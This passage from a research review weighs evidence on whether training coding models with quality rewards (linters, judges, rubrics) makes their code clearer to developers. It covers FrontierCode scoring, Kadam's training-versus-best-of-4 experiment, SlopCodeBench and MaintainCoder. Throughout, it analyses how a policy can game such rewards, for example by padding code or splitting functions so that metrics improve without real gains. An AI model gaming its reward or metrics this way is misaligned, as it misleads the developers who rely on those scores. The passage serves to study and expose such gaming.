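In *Introducing SWE 1.6*, Choudhury, Baronio and colleagues (2026) add that the preview sometimes repeated the same reasoning in a loop and took too many turns on simple tasks. Part of their remedy was a length penalty, which lowers the reward for unnecessarily long attempts. When they trained with the penalty, the number of turns stayed flat during training, and the model solved a similar share of tasks as it did without the penalty.

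This kind of controlled comparison is missing for the quality rubrics. This one doesn't concern readability, though, because the penalty applies to the agent's whole attempt, including its reasoning and tool calls. An agent can take fewer turns and still submit a long, confusing patch.

### How FrontierCode scores a patch

Cognition's main evidence about code quality comes from FrontierCode, its own benchmark. More than 20 open-source maintainers built the tasks from repositories they maintain, and each spent over 40 hours per task. Lu and colleagues describe these checks:

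| What the benchmark checks | How it does so |
|---|---|
| Whether the patch works | Hidden tests, which a language model may first adapt to the names the patch uses |
| Whether the project still builds and passes its own checks | The project's build, lint and test commands |
| Whether the agent's own tests are useful | They must fail on the original code |
| Whether the patch stays within scope | Limits on the files and number of lines it changes, and sometimes a language model's verdict |
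| Whether the code is readable and follows conventions | A language model's grade, based on written instructions |

Maintainers mark each criterion as a blocker, meaning that failing it would stop a merge, or a non-blocker. Most blockers concern what the code does, but some concern scope, performance or design. Readability, style and type safety are usually non-blockers. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other patch scores the weighted share of all criteria that it meets.

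Suppose a rubric for the 5% member discount in `order_total` has 10 points. Passing the tests is worth 6 and staying within scope is worth 2. Both are blockers, so a patch that fails either one scores zero regardless of its other points. Clear names and useful comments are worth 1 point each. The earlier patch, with its parameter `m` and a comment restating the code, scores 0.8, while the version with `is_member` and a named constant scores 1.0. The scoring therefore works like a correctness gate that also includes some design requirements.

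Cognition also reports a pass rate, the share of attempts that clear every blocker. A working patch can fail a blocker on scope or design, so the pass rate measures more than correctness. In one post, Cognition reported that Claude Sonnet 5 had a pass rate of 57.6% and a score of 53.8% on all 150 tasks in an early version of the benchmark.

If Sonnet 5's score of 53.8 and its pass rate of 57.6% come from the same attempts, its passing patches earned an average of 93% of the available points. It lost 42.4 points by failing blockers and 3.8 on non-blockers, so making every passing patch perfectly readable could have raised its score by at most 3.8 points.

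That 93% also overstates how well the passing patches did on quality, because every passing patch automatically earns all the points for blockers. Lu and colleagues don't publish the weights, but if blockers carried 80% of the weight, as in the discount example, passing patches would have earned about two-thirds of the non-blocker points.

They also do not report how often the language model's readability grades agree with the maintainers' grades. As a precaution, each task's author tries to get a passing score with a deliberately wrong solution, and writes a valid but unusual one to check that the rubric accepts it. The author also writes four solutions of different quality to see whether the scores separate them. These steps test the rubric on only a few solutions, and a policy trained against similar rubrics may write code that resembles none of them.

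Version 2.0, from October 2026, has 43% more blockers and emphasizes thoroughness more. For example, if a bug in one function also exists in a similar function that the request doesn't mention, a thorough agent fixes both. Cognition describes thoroughness criteria as correctness conditions that an agent should infer from the request and the codebase. These criteria make the benchmark more realistic, but they also make its score depend more on behavior.

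### What the scores show about training

Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026) gives scores from late November, including those of several leading models. The table also gives these models' results on Terminal-Bench 4.1, which tests agents on tasks with much more detailed instructions.

| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 | Terminal-Bench 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.3 | 65.8 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 46.2 | 65.2 |
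| GPT-6.2 Sol | 43.8 | 61.5 |
| SWE-2.1 | 41.3 | 50.0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.9 | 38.8 |
| Muse Wonder | 25.3 | 47.0 |
| SWE-2 | 24.1 | 24.2 |
| Kimi K3.1 | 19.9 | 59.7 |

Cognition's models have improved quickly on FrontierCode. If quality rewards were the main reason, we would expect larger gains there than on benchmarks that mostly check behavior. The next table compares three of these models with the ones Cognition started from, and SWE-2.1 with its predecessor. The benchmark versions differ between rows, so only the two scores within each cell can be compared with each other.

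| Model | Compared with | FrontierCode | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-1.7 | Kimi K2.7 | 30.1 → 42.3 | 72.7 → 81.5 |
| SWE-2 | Kimi K3 | 44.2 → 50.0 | 88.3 → 92.8 |
| SWE-2 Flash | Inkling-Small | 3.2 → 24.0 | 0.9 → 20.0 |
| SWE-2.1 | SWE-2 | 24.1 → 41.3 | 24.2 → 50.0 |

Apart from SWE-1.7, where FrontierCode improved somewhat more, the gains on the two benchmarks are similar or Terminal-Bench's is larger. This looks more like a general improvement in ability than a specific improvement in code quality, and Cognition's own explanations mostly agree:

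- Pan, Baronio and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-1.7*, say that their principles of good software engineering now guide training as well as evaluation. But they attribute the model's progress to better infrastructure, more stable training, higher-quality data and new techniques for long tasks.
- In Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), the main addition is an algorithm that trains the model at every level of reasoning effort in a single run.
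- Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2 Flash* (2026) credits a new training stage before reinforcement learning.
- For SWE-2.1, Cognition says that much of the gain in coding came from targeting general intelligence and long tasks.

The choice of starting model also affects scores. On the version of FrontierCode used for SWE-1.7, SWE-1.6 scored 9.4%, while Kimi K2.7 scored 30.1% before Cognition trained it.

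Comparisons with other companies' models suggest that Cognition's training also teaches something more specific than general coding ability. Kimi K3.1 beats SWE-2.1 by almost 10 points on Terminal-Bench but gets less than half of SWE-2.1's score on FrontierCode. Muse Spark Open and SWE-2 Flash score 60.0 and 60.1 on DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, but 6.2 and 24.0 on FrontierCode 2.0. Cognition's models may have learned to write patches that maintainers would merge, or to meet the kinds of criteria that Cognition likes to write.

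These explanations are hard to separate because the same people work on both the training and the benchmark. All ten named FrontierCode authors also co-wrote the SWE-1.7 post. Cognition keeps the tasks private, which makes it harder for other companies' models to learn them, but its own researchers review every one.

SWE-2 led its starting model, Kimi K3, by 5.8 points on FrontierCode 1.1 and by 6.2 points on version 2.0, which came out about seven weeks after Cognition released SWE-2. This is evidence that SWE-2 did not simply learn the tasks in the older version. The same check isn't available for SWE-2.1, which made the much larger jump, because it came out after version 2.0.

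The composite score combines fixing bugs, staying within scope and writing clear code, so even a gain that carries over to new tasks could come from any of the three. Cognition could separate them by publishing scores for the readability criteria alone, among patches that pass every blocker. To find out what the quality rubrics contribute, it could train two models from the same starting point, one with the rubrics and one without, and have outside maintainers review the patches without knowing which model wrote them.

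## Whether the trained models' code is clearer to developers

Having outside maintainers compare two models' patches would be a stronger test than most published studies have used. Researchers usually check a model trained for code quality with the same tool that supplied its reward. The table below ranks possible tests from weakest to strongest by how hard it is for a model to do well by learning only surface features.

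| Test | What researchers do | Result if the policy learned only surface features |
|---|---|---|
| Training instrument | Score new code with the linter, judge or reward model that supplied the reward | The score rises, just as it would after a real improvement |
| Independent measure | Score the code with something that neither training nor selection used | The training score rises but this one barely moves |
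| Blinded preference | Show developers code from two models without saying which is which | Developers may still prefer the trained model's code because it looks tidy |
| Comprehension task | Have developers answer questions about the code, and record time and errors | Developers are no faster and make as many mistakes |
| Later change | Have someone else modify the code, and record time and what breaks | The change takes as long and breaks as much |

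With a docstring and type annotations added, the terse `order_total` gets a perfect quality score from `codequal_analyzer`, and many developers would probably prefer it to the version without them. It is hardly any easier to explain or change, but only the last two tests would show this.

The number of participants matters as well as the kind of test, so a comprehension task with six students may tell us less than a blinded comparison with a hundred developers.

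### What training studies have measured

Kadam's review covers 628 studies published between July 2021 and October 2026, of which 124 trained a model. Of these, 114 measured correctness, but only 15 measured a quality other than the one they targeted. The review treats readability and maintainability as one quality, and efficiency and security as two others. Studies that trained a model to write more readable or maintainable code therefore rarely checked whether the code became slower or less secure.

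That count doesn't show how many studies used an independent measure of their own target, because a study could measure readability in two separate ways and still not be one of the 15. A more informative figure is that about a fifth of the training studies included any human evaluation. Most training studies target efficiency or security, so the share in which people judged readability is probably much smaller.

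Many of the other studies evaluated their models' code with the same tool they used to reward it in training. REAL, for example, used Mypy both to reward its models and to classify their code as clean. Code that passes such a check can still be unacceptable to a reader. Kadam cites a user study of CORE, a system that uses language models to fix problems found by a code analyzer, in which reviewers rejected 55% of the revisions that had satisfied the analyzer.

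### Training compared with best-of-4

Kadam also ran his own experiment, which is the most informative so far because it tests several training methods with several independent measures. He trained two of Google's Gemma 4 models, one with 31 billion parameters and one with about 25 billion, of which it uses only 3.8 billion for each token. Each model went through fine-tuning on solutions without analyzer findings, DPO on pairs that favored fewer findings, and GRPO with a reward for passing the tests and having no findings. The findings came from Pylint, Bandit and Safety, which checks for packages with known vulnerabilities.

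The baseline was best-of-4 on the untrained model. The model wrote four answers to each task, a program discarded those that failed the examples in the task description, and the remaining answer with the lowest weighted total of findings was selected. The trained models also wrote four answers to each task, with the same selection process, so the baseline and the trained models made the same number of model calls and differed only in their model weights.

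Using the analyzer to choose among several samples from the untrained model is a fairer baseline than a single answer, because anyone who can compute an analyzer reward can do this without training. If the trained model does no better than this baseline, training has mostly made it produce answers that the original model could already write and the analyzer could already pick out.

| Model and method | Maintainability issues per 1,000 lines | Cognitive complexity | Judge's score (1 to 5) |
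|---|---|---|---|
| 31 billion, untrained, one answer | 26.52 | 9.83 | 3.74 |
| Untrained, best of 4 | 19.23 | 8.86 | 4.48 |
| Fine-tuning, best of 4 | 16.73 | 8.46 | 4.54 |
| DPO, best of 4 | 15.08 | 8.73 | 4.51 |
| GRPO, best of 4 | 12.93 | 8.39 | 4.51 |
| 26B-A4B, untrained, one answer | 28.89 | 9.69 | 3.96 |
| Untrained, best of 4 | 20.65 | 9.91 | 4.27 |
| Fine-tuning, best of 4 | 18.08 | 9.61 | 4.37 |
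| DPO, best of 4 | 16.68 | 9.71 | 4.19 |
| GRPO, best of 4 | 13.96 | 9.37 | 4.44 |

On the 31-billion-parameter model, GRPO removed a third of the issues that remained after best-of-4, but the judge's score rose by only 0.03. The total gain was 0.77 points, from 3.74 to 4.51, and sampling and selection account for 0.74 of it. Without the best-of-4 row, the whole gain would appear to come from training.

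The issue counts come from SonarQube, which also imports reports from Pylint, Bandit and Safety, so they closely resemble the measure used in training. The independent measures are cognitive complexity, the judge's scores (from Claude Opus 5.5), and the ratings that two engineers gave a sample of the code without knowing which method had produced it. The study also covered prompting and other techniques, and the average human rating for each technique was within 0.19 points of the rating for best-of-4. The three training methods differed from best-of-4 by only 0.02 to 0.07 points.

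### What the intervals allow

Kadam gives a 95% margin for each difference. These are the results for GRPO compared with best-of-4:

| Measure | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Issues per 1,000 lines, 31 billion | −6.30 | −8.47 to −4.13 |
| Cognitive complexity, 31 billion | −0.47 | −1.39 to +0.45 |
| Judge's score, 31 billion | +0.03 | −0.08 to +0.14 |
| Human rating, both models | +0.07 | about −0.19 to +0.33 |

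The drop in issues is clearly real. The other intervals include zero, so the data are consistent with no improvement but don't prove there was none. The interval for the human ratings extends to a gain of a third of a point, which developers might well notice. The 440 rated outputs covered four models and up to eleven methods, so if the sample was evenly divided, only about 20 outputs came from GRPO-trained models.

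The smaller Gemma model is an exception. GRPO raised its judge score by 0.17, well beyond the margin of 0.06, and fine-tuning raised it by 0.10, but DPO lowered it by 0.08. Across the two models, a second judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, also found one clear gain for GRPO, one clear gain for fine-tuning and one clear loss for DPO. Some of the training therefore seems to have improved more than the issue count, but best-of-4 raised the smaller model's score by 0.31 without any training.

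The larger model may also have had little room to improve its score from the judge, since its best-of-4 code already scored 4.48 out of 5. This can't explain the complexity result, because the complexity measure was not close to a limit.

Another technique in the experiment shows more directly that code with fewer analyzer findings is not necessarily clearer. When the untrained 31-billion-parameter model revised its own code in response to analyzer findings, issues fell to 10.19 per thousand lines, lower than with GRPO. But the judge gave the technique a score of 3.94, compared with 4.48 for best-of-4. The judge also rated it below best-of-4 on the other three models.

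Choosing the ordinary sample with the fewest findings went along with much better judge scores, but reducing findings further did not. One plausible reason is that such a sample tends to be better in several ways, while a model that revises or trains against the findings can remove them without improving anything else.

### How far the experiment generalizes

Kadam is the review's only author, and he and his colleagues did the rating. Claude Opus 5.5 did much of the study screening and data extraction. A second person checked a sample of the extracted entries and disagreed with about 21% of them on whether an effect was positive or negative. Kadam reviewed the extraction himself, but the review's counts are best read as approximate.

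Most of the tasks in the training experiment were short Python problems. The readability tasks also specified what was wanted, such as clear names or a certain number of modules, so training had less to add. A model trained on quality might show a larger advantage on tasks without such instructions. The scores also include wrong answers, so a method that produced more short, broken programs could seem to write tidier code than it did.

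The baseline also used analyzer findings, which makes it harder to beat on issue counts but means the experiment mainly compares two ways of using the same signal. Because all three kinds of training used analyzers, the central result is evidence only about linter rewards. It can't show what a good rubric judge or a reward model such as Themis would achieve as a training reward.

Best-of-4 generates four answers every time someone uses the model, while a trained model can apply what it has learned in a single answer. In a separate comparison on the 31-billion-parameter Gemma, Kadam reran 66 published techniques, ten of which trained the model. Most of those ten needed about one call per task. Seven of the ten improved every quality measure they targeted compared with a single answer from the untrained model, three did so compared with best-of-2, and none did so compared with roughly best-of-4.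 These counts don't account for margins of error, and they include methods for security and efficiency. They suggest that training can save computation when the model is used, even when it doesn't produce better code than sampling several answers.

Sampling more answers also reduced some of the benefits of training. When Kadam allowed 16 answers per task, GRPO was the only one of the three training methods that still produced code with clearly fewer issues than best-of-n on the untrained model.

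### Why annotators preferred the small model's code

Robeyns and Aitchison's annotators preferred the quality-trained model's code in 78.6% of blinded comparisons. This seems to conflict with Kadam's human ratings, which barely changed, but the two experiments differ enough that both results could be right.

The preference result comes from Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters, about a tenth the size of Kadam's larger model. A weak model's code has more unused imports and pointless exception handlers for training to remove. Similarly, in Kadam's experiment, best-of-4 removed more issues per thousand lines from the three open models (7.29 to 8.24) than from the stronger Claude Opus 5.5 (6.05).

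Robeyns and Aitchison compared their model with a control trained without the quality reward. They did not compare it with a control that generates several answers and has an analyzer pick the best, which might have made up much of the difference. Someone could check this cheaply by having the same kind of annotators also judge the best of four answers from the control, as picked by an analyzer.

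The annotators also answered a different question from Kadam's raters, who used a written scale for readability and maintainability. The annotators' instruction was "Choose which code snippet you think is of higher quality", so they could favor a snippet because it worked.

Forced choices can also reveal small differences that ratings miss. Suppose the trained model's code is on average 0.24 points better on a five-point scale, with a standard deviation of 0.3 between tasks. If annotators always noticed which snippet was better, they would choose the trained model's code about 79% of the time. A rating study with a margin of 0.26 would probably not detect the same difference. A preference of 78.6% therefore shows that annotators usually found one model's code better, but not that they found it much better.

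The results suggest that an analyzer reward can noticeably improve how a small model's code looks to developers. With a stronger model, most of that improvement comes from sampling and selection, and training on the same analyzers adds little that people or judges can detect.

### How length distorts the results

Judges and reward models can favor longer answers, while rewards based only on analyzer findings tend to favor shorter ones. If researchers evaluate a trained model with a measure that has the same bias as the reward, they will see an improvement even when the model has added useless comments or deleted a necessary check.

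Dividing the number of issues by the number of lines creates the opposite problem, because padding the code lowers the rate. For padding alone to explain GRPO's drop from 19.23 to 12.93 issues, the code would have to be about 49% longer. That is a large increase, but padding could account for part of the drop and real fixes for the rest.

Kadam adjusted the judges' scores for length. Best-of-4 answers were 2% to 13% shorter than single answers, so padding didn't cause their lower issue rates. Best-of-4 also kept its lead over prompting, planning and self-review when Kadam counted issues per solution.

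A preference for longer code probably doesn't explain why blinded annotators favored Robeyns and Aitchison's quality-trained model either, since that model wrote shorter code on average. But some annotators may prefer short code for its own sake, and the overall average doesn't show which snippet was shorter in each pair.

Measuring developers' time and errors accounts for code length more directly than asking them to rate the code. Comments that only restate the code take time to read without making developers' answers more accurate. If a trained model saves lines by dropping error handling, raters may not notice, but the omission may cause problems for developers who have to build on the code.

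### The comprehension test still to be done

Kadam asked people for their opinion of the code rather than testing their comprehension, as did Robeyns and Aitchison. Neither study recorded how long people took to understand the code or what they got wrong. Kirchner and colleagues set a time limit and checked people's answers in their prover-verifier experiment, but the material was grade-school mathematics rather than code.

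Opinions are a poor substitute, because people overestimate how well they understand code, and tidy formatting or a confident docstring could make this worse.

A useful test wouldn't have to be very large. Suppose developers answer 60% of questions correctly about code from a model trained on tests alone, and 70% about code from a quality-trained version. Researchers would need about 350 answers for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Thirty-five developers could provide these by answering ten questions about each model's code, on different tasks. A real study might need more answers, because one developer's answers aren't fully independent.

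The questions would have to cover the code's purpose and hidden assumptions as well as its output. The study should also include best-of-n code from the untrained model, for the same reason as in Kadam's experiment.

### When agents extend their own code

The two best-developed tests based on later changes compare ordinary models, prompts and pipelines. Neither compares a quality-trained model with an otherwise identical control, but they still show what such tests can reveal and how easily the results can mislead.

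*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 36 problems divided into 196 stages. At each stage, an agent receives new requirements and its own code from the previous stage, but no record of its earlier reasoning. One problem starts with a tool for searching Python files. Later stages add JavaScript and C++, then searches based on program structure, then automatic fixes, and finally Go, Rust and Java. An agent that built Python's rules into the whole program has to rewrite much of it to support the other languages.

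Besides running hidden tests, the researchers track verbosity and structural erosion. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. Erosion measures how much of a program's complexity sits in functions that are already complicated. Each function gets a mass:

mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of a program's total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. For example, a function with complexity 12 and 100 lines has a mass of 120. If the program's other functions all have a complexity of 10 or less and a combined mass of 80, erosion is 120/200, or 0.6.

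Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs, compared with 53% of the histories of 473 human-maintained Python repositories. Verbosity rose in 75.5% of the runs. Erosion also grew about five times as much per stage of an agent's run as per sampled commit in a typical repository, although a stage and a commit can involve very different amounts of work. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 kept adding cases to its `main()` function, which grew from 38 lines to 240.

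GPT-5.5 did best, passing every test at 14.8% of the stages. Newer models probably do better. When Kadam ran the benchmark on thirteen models, most of them more recent, the ones that solved more repository-level tasks also had much less erosion (a correlation of −0.97).

In a prompting experiment, Orlanski and colleagues told three models to avoid a list of habits that make code verbose or overcomplicated. GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of stages it passed also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. For most of the models, the code started out cleaner and then got worse at about the same rate. Only GPT-5.4's code improved as the problems progressed. A reward that grades one finished answer at a time might have the same limitation, because it doesn't reward the policy for preparing for the next request.

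Erosion is still a score computed from the code, so a policy could learn to lower it without making the code clearer to developers. For example, splitting the 100-line function above at an arbitrary point could produce two functions with complexities of 6 and 7. Erosion would then fall from 0.6 to zero, even if the two halves were harder to follow than the original.

The tests are harder to game, but they don't isolate the quality of the code either. The agents passed the core tests in 64.6% of first stages but only 35.5% of final ones, while the cost per stage more than doubled. Poor early design may have caused some of this, but the programs had also become larger. Each agent also extends its own code, so a capable agent benefits both from writing better code and from being better at changing whatever it wrote.

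### When another model makes the change

In *MaintainCoder*, Wang, Ling and colleagues (2025) removed that second advantage by having the same model, GPT-4o-mini, modify all the code being compared. They took problems from five existing benchmarks and changed the requirements in four ways: adding a feature, altering the inputs or outputs, switching to a different data structure, and requiring specific error handling. Among other results, they report the share of changes for which at least one of five attempts passed the new tests.

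MaintainCoder itself is a pipeline of prompted models that analyze the requirements, choose a design and write the code. It involves no training. These are results for code that GPT-4o-mini wrote for the medium-difficulty problems, with and without pipelines:

| How the original code was written | Maintainability Index | Changes that passed | Lines changed, relative to the original | Lines changed |
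|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 63.3 | 35.5% | 140% | 17.0 |
| AgentCoder, another pipeline | 63.3 | 21.0% | 66.3% | 20.1 |
| MaintainCoder | 69.5 | 50.5% | 29.4% | 19.0 |

The first two rows have the same Maintainability Index, but changes to the plain model's code succeeded far more often. A reward based on the index would have been the same for both.

GPT-4o-mini changed slightly more lines, even though the percentage fell from 140% to 29.4%. The percentage fell because the original programs were longer, having grown from roughly 12 lines to 65, judging by the figures. Wang and colleagues argue that relative change is the better measure, since good restructuring often adds lines. But padding that nobody has to edit later would also lower the percentage, so a policy rewarded on it could learn to write longer code.

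The share of successful changes doesn't have this problem, and it rose substantially, from 35.5% to 50.5%. But much of that rise seems to come from starting with code that works, and it is less clear how much reflects better design. MaintainCoder also runs its code against a sample test and repairs it before anyone requests a change. When the researchers removed this repair step, the success rate fell to 40.0%. When they removed the design review instead, it fell only to 49.0%. With DeepSeek-V3 as the underlying model, changes succeeded 62.5% of the time with the full pipeline, 59.5% with the plain model, and only 48.5% with the pipeline without its repair step.
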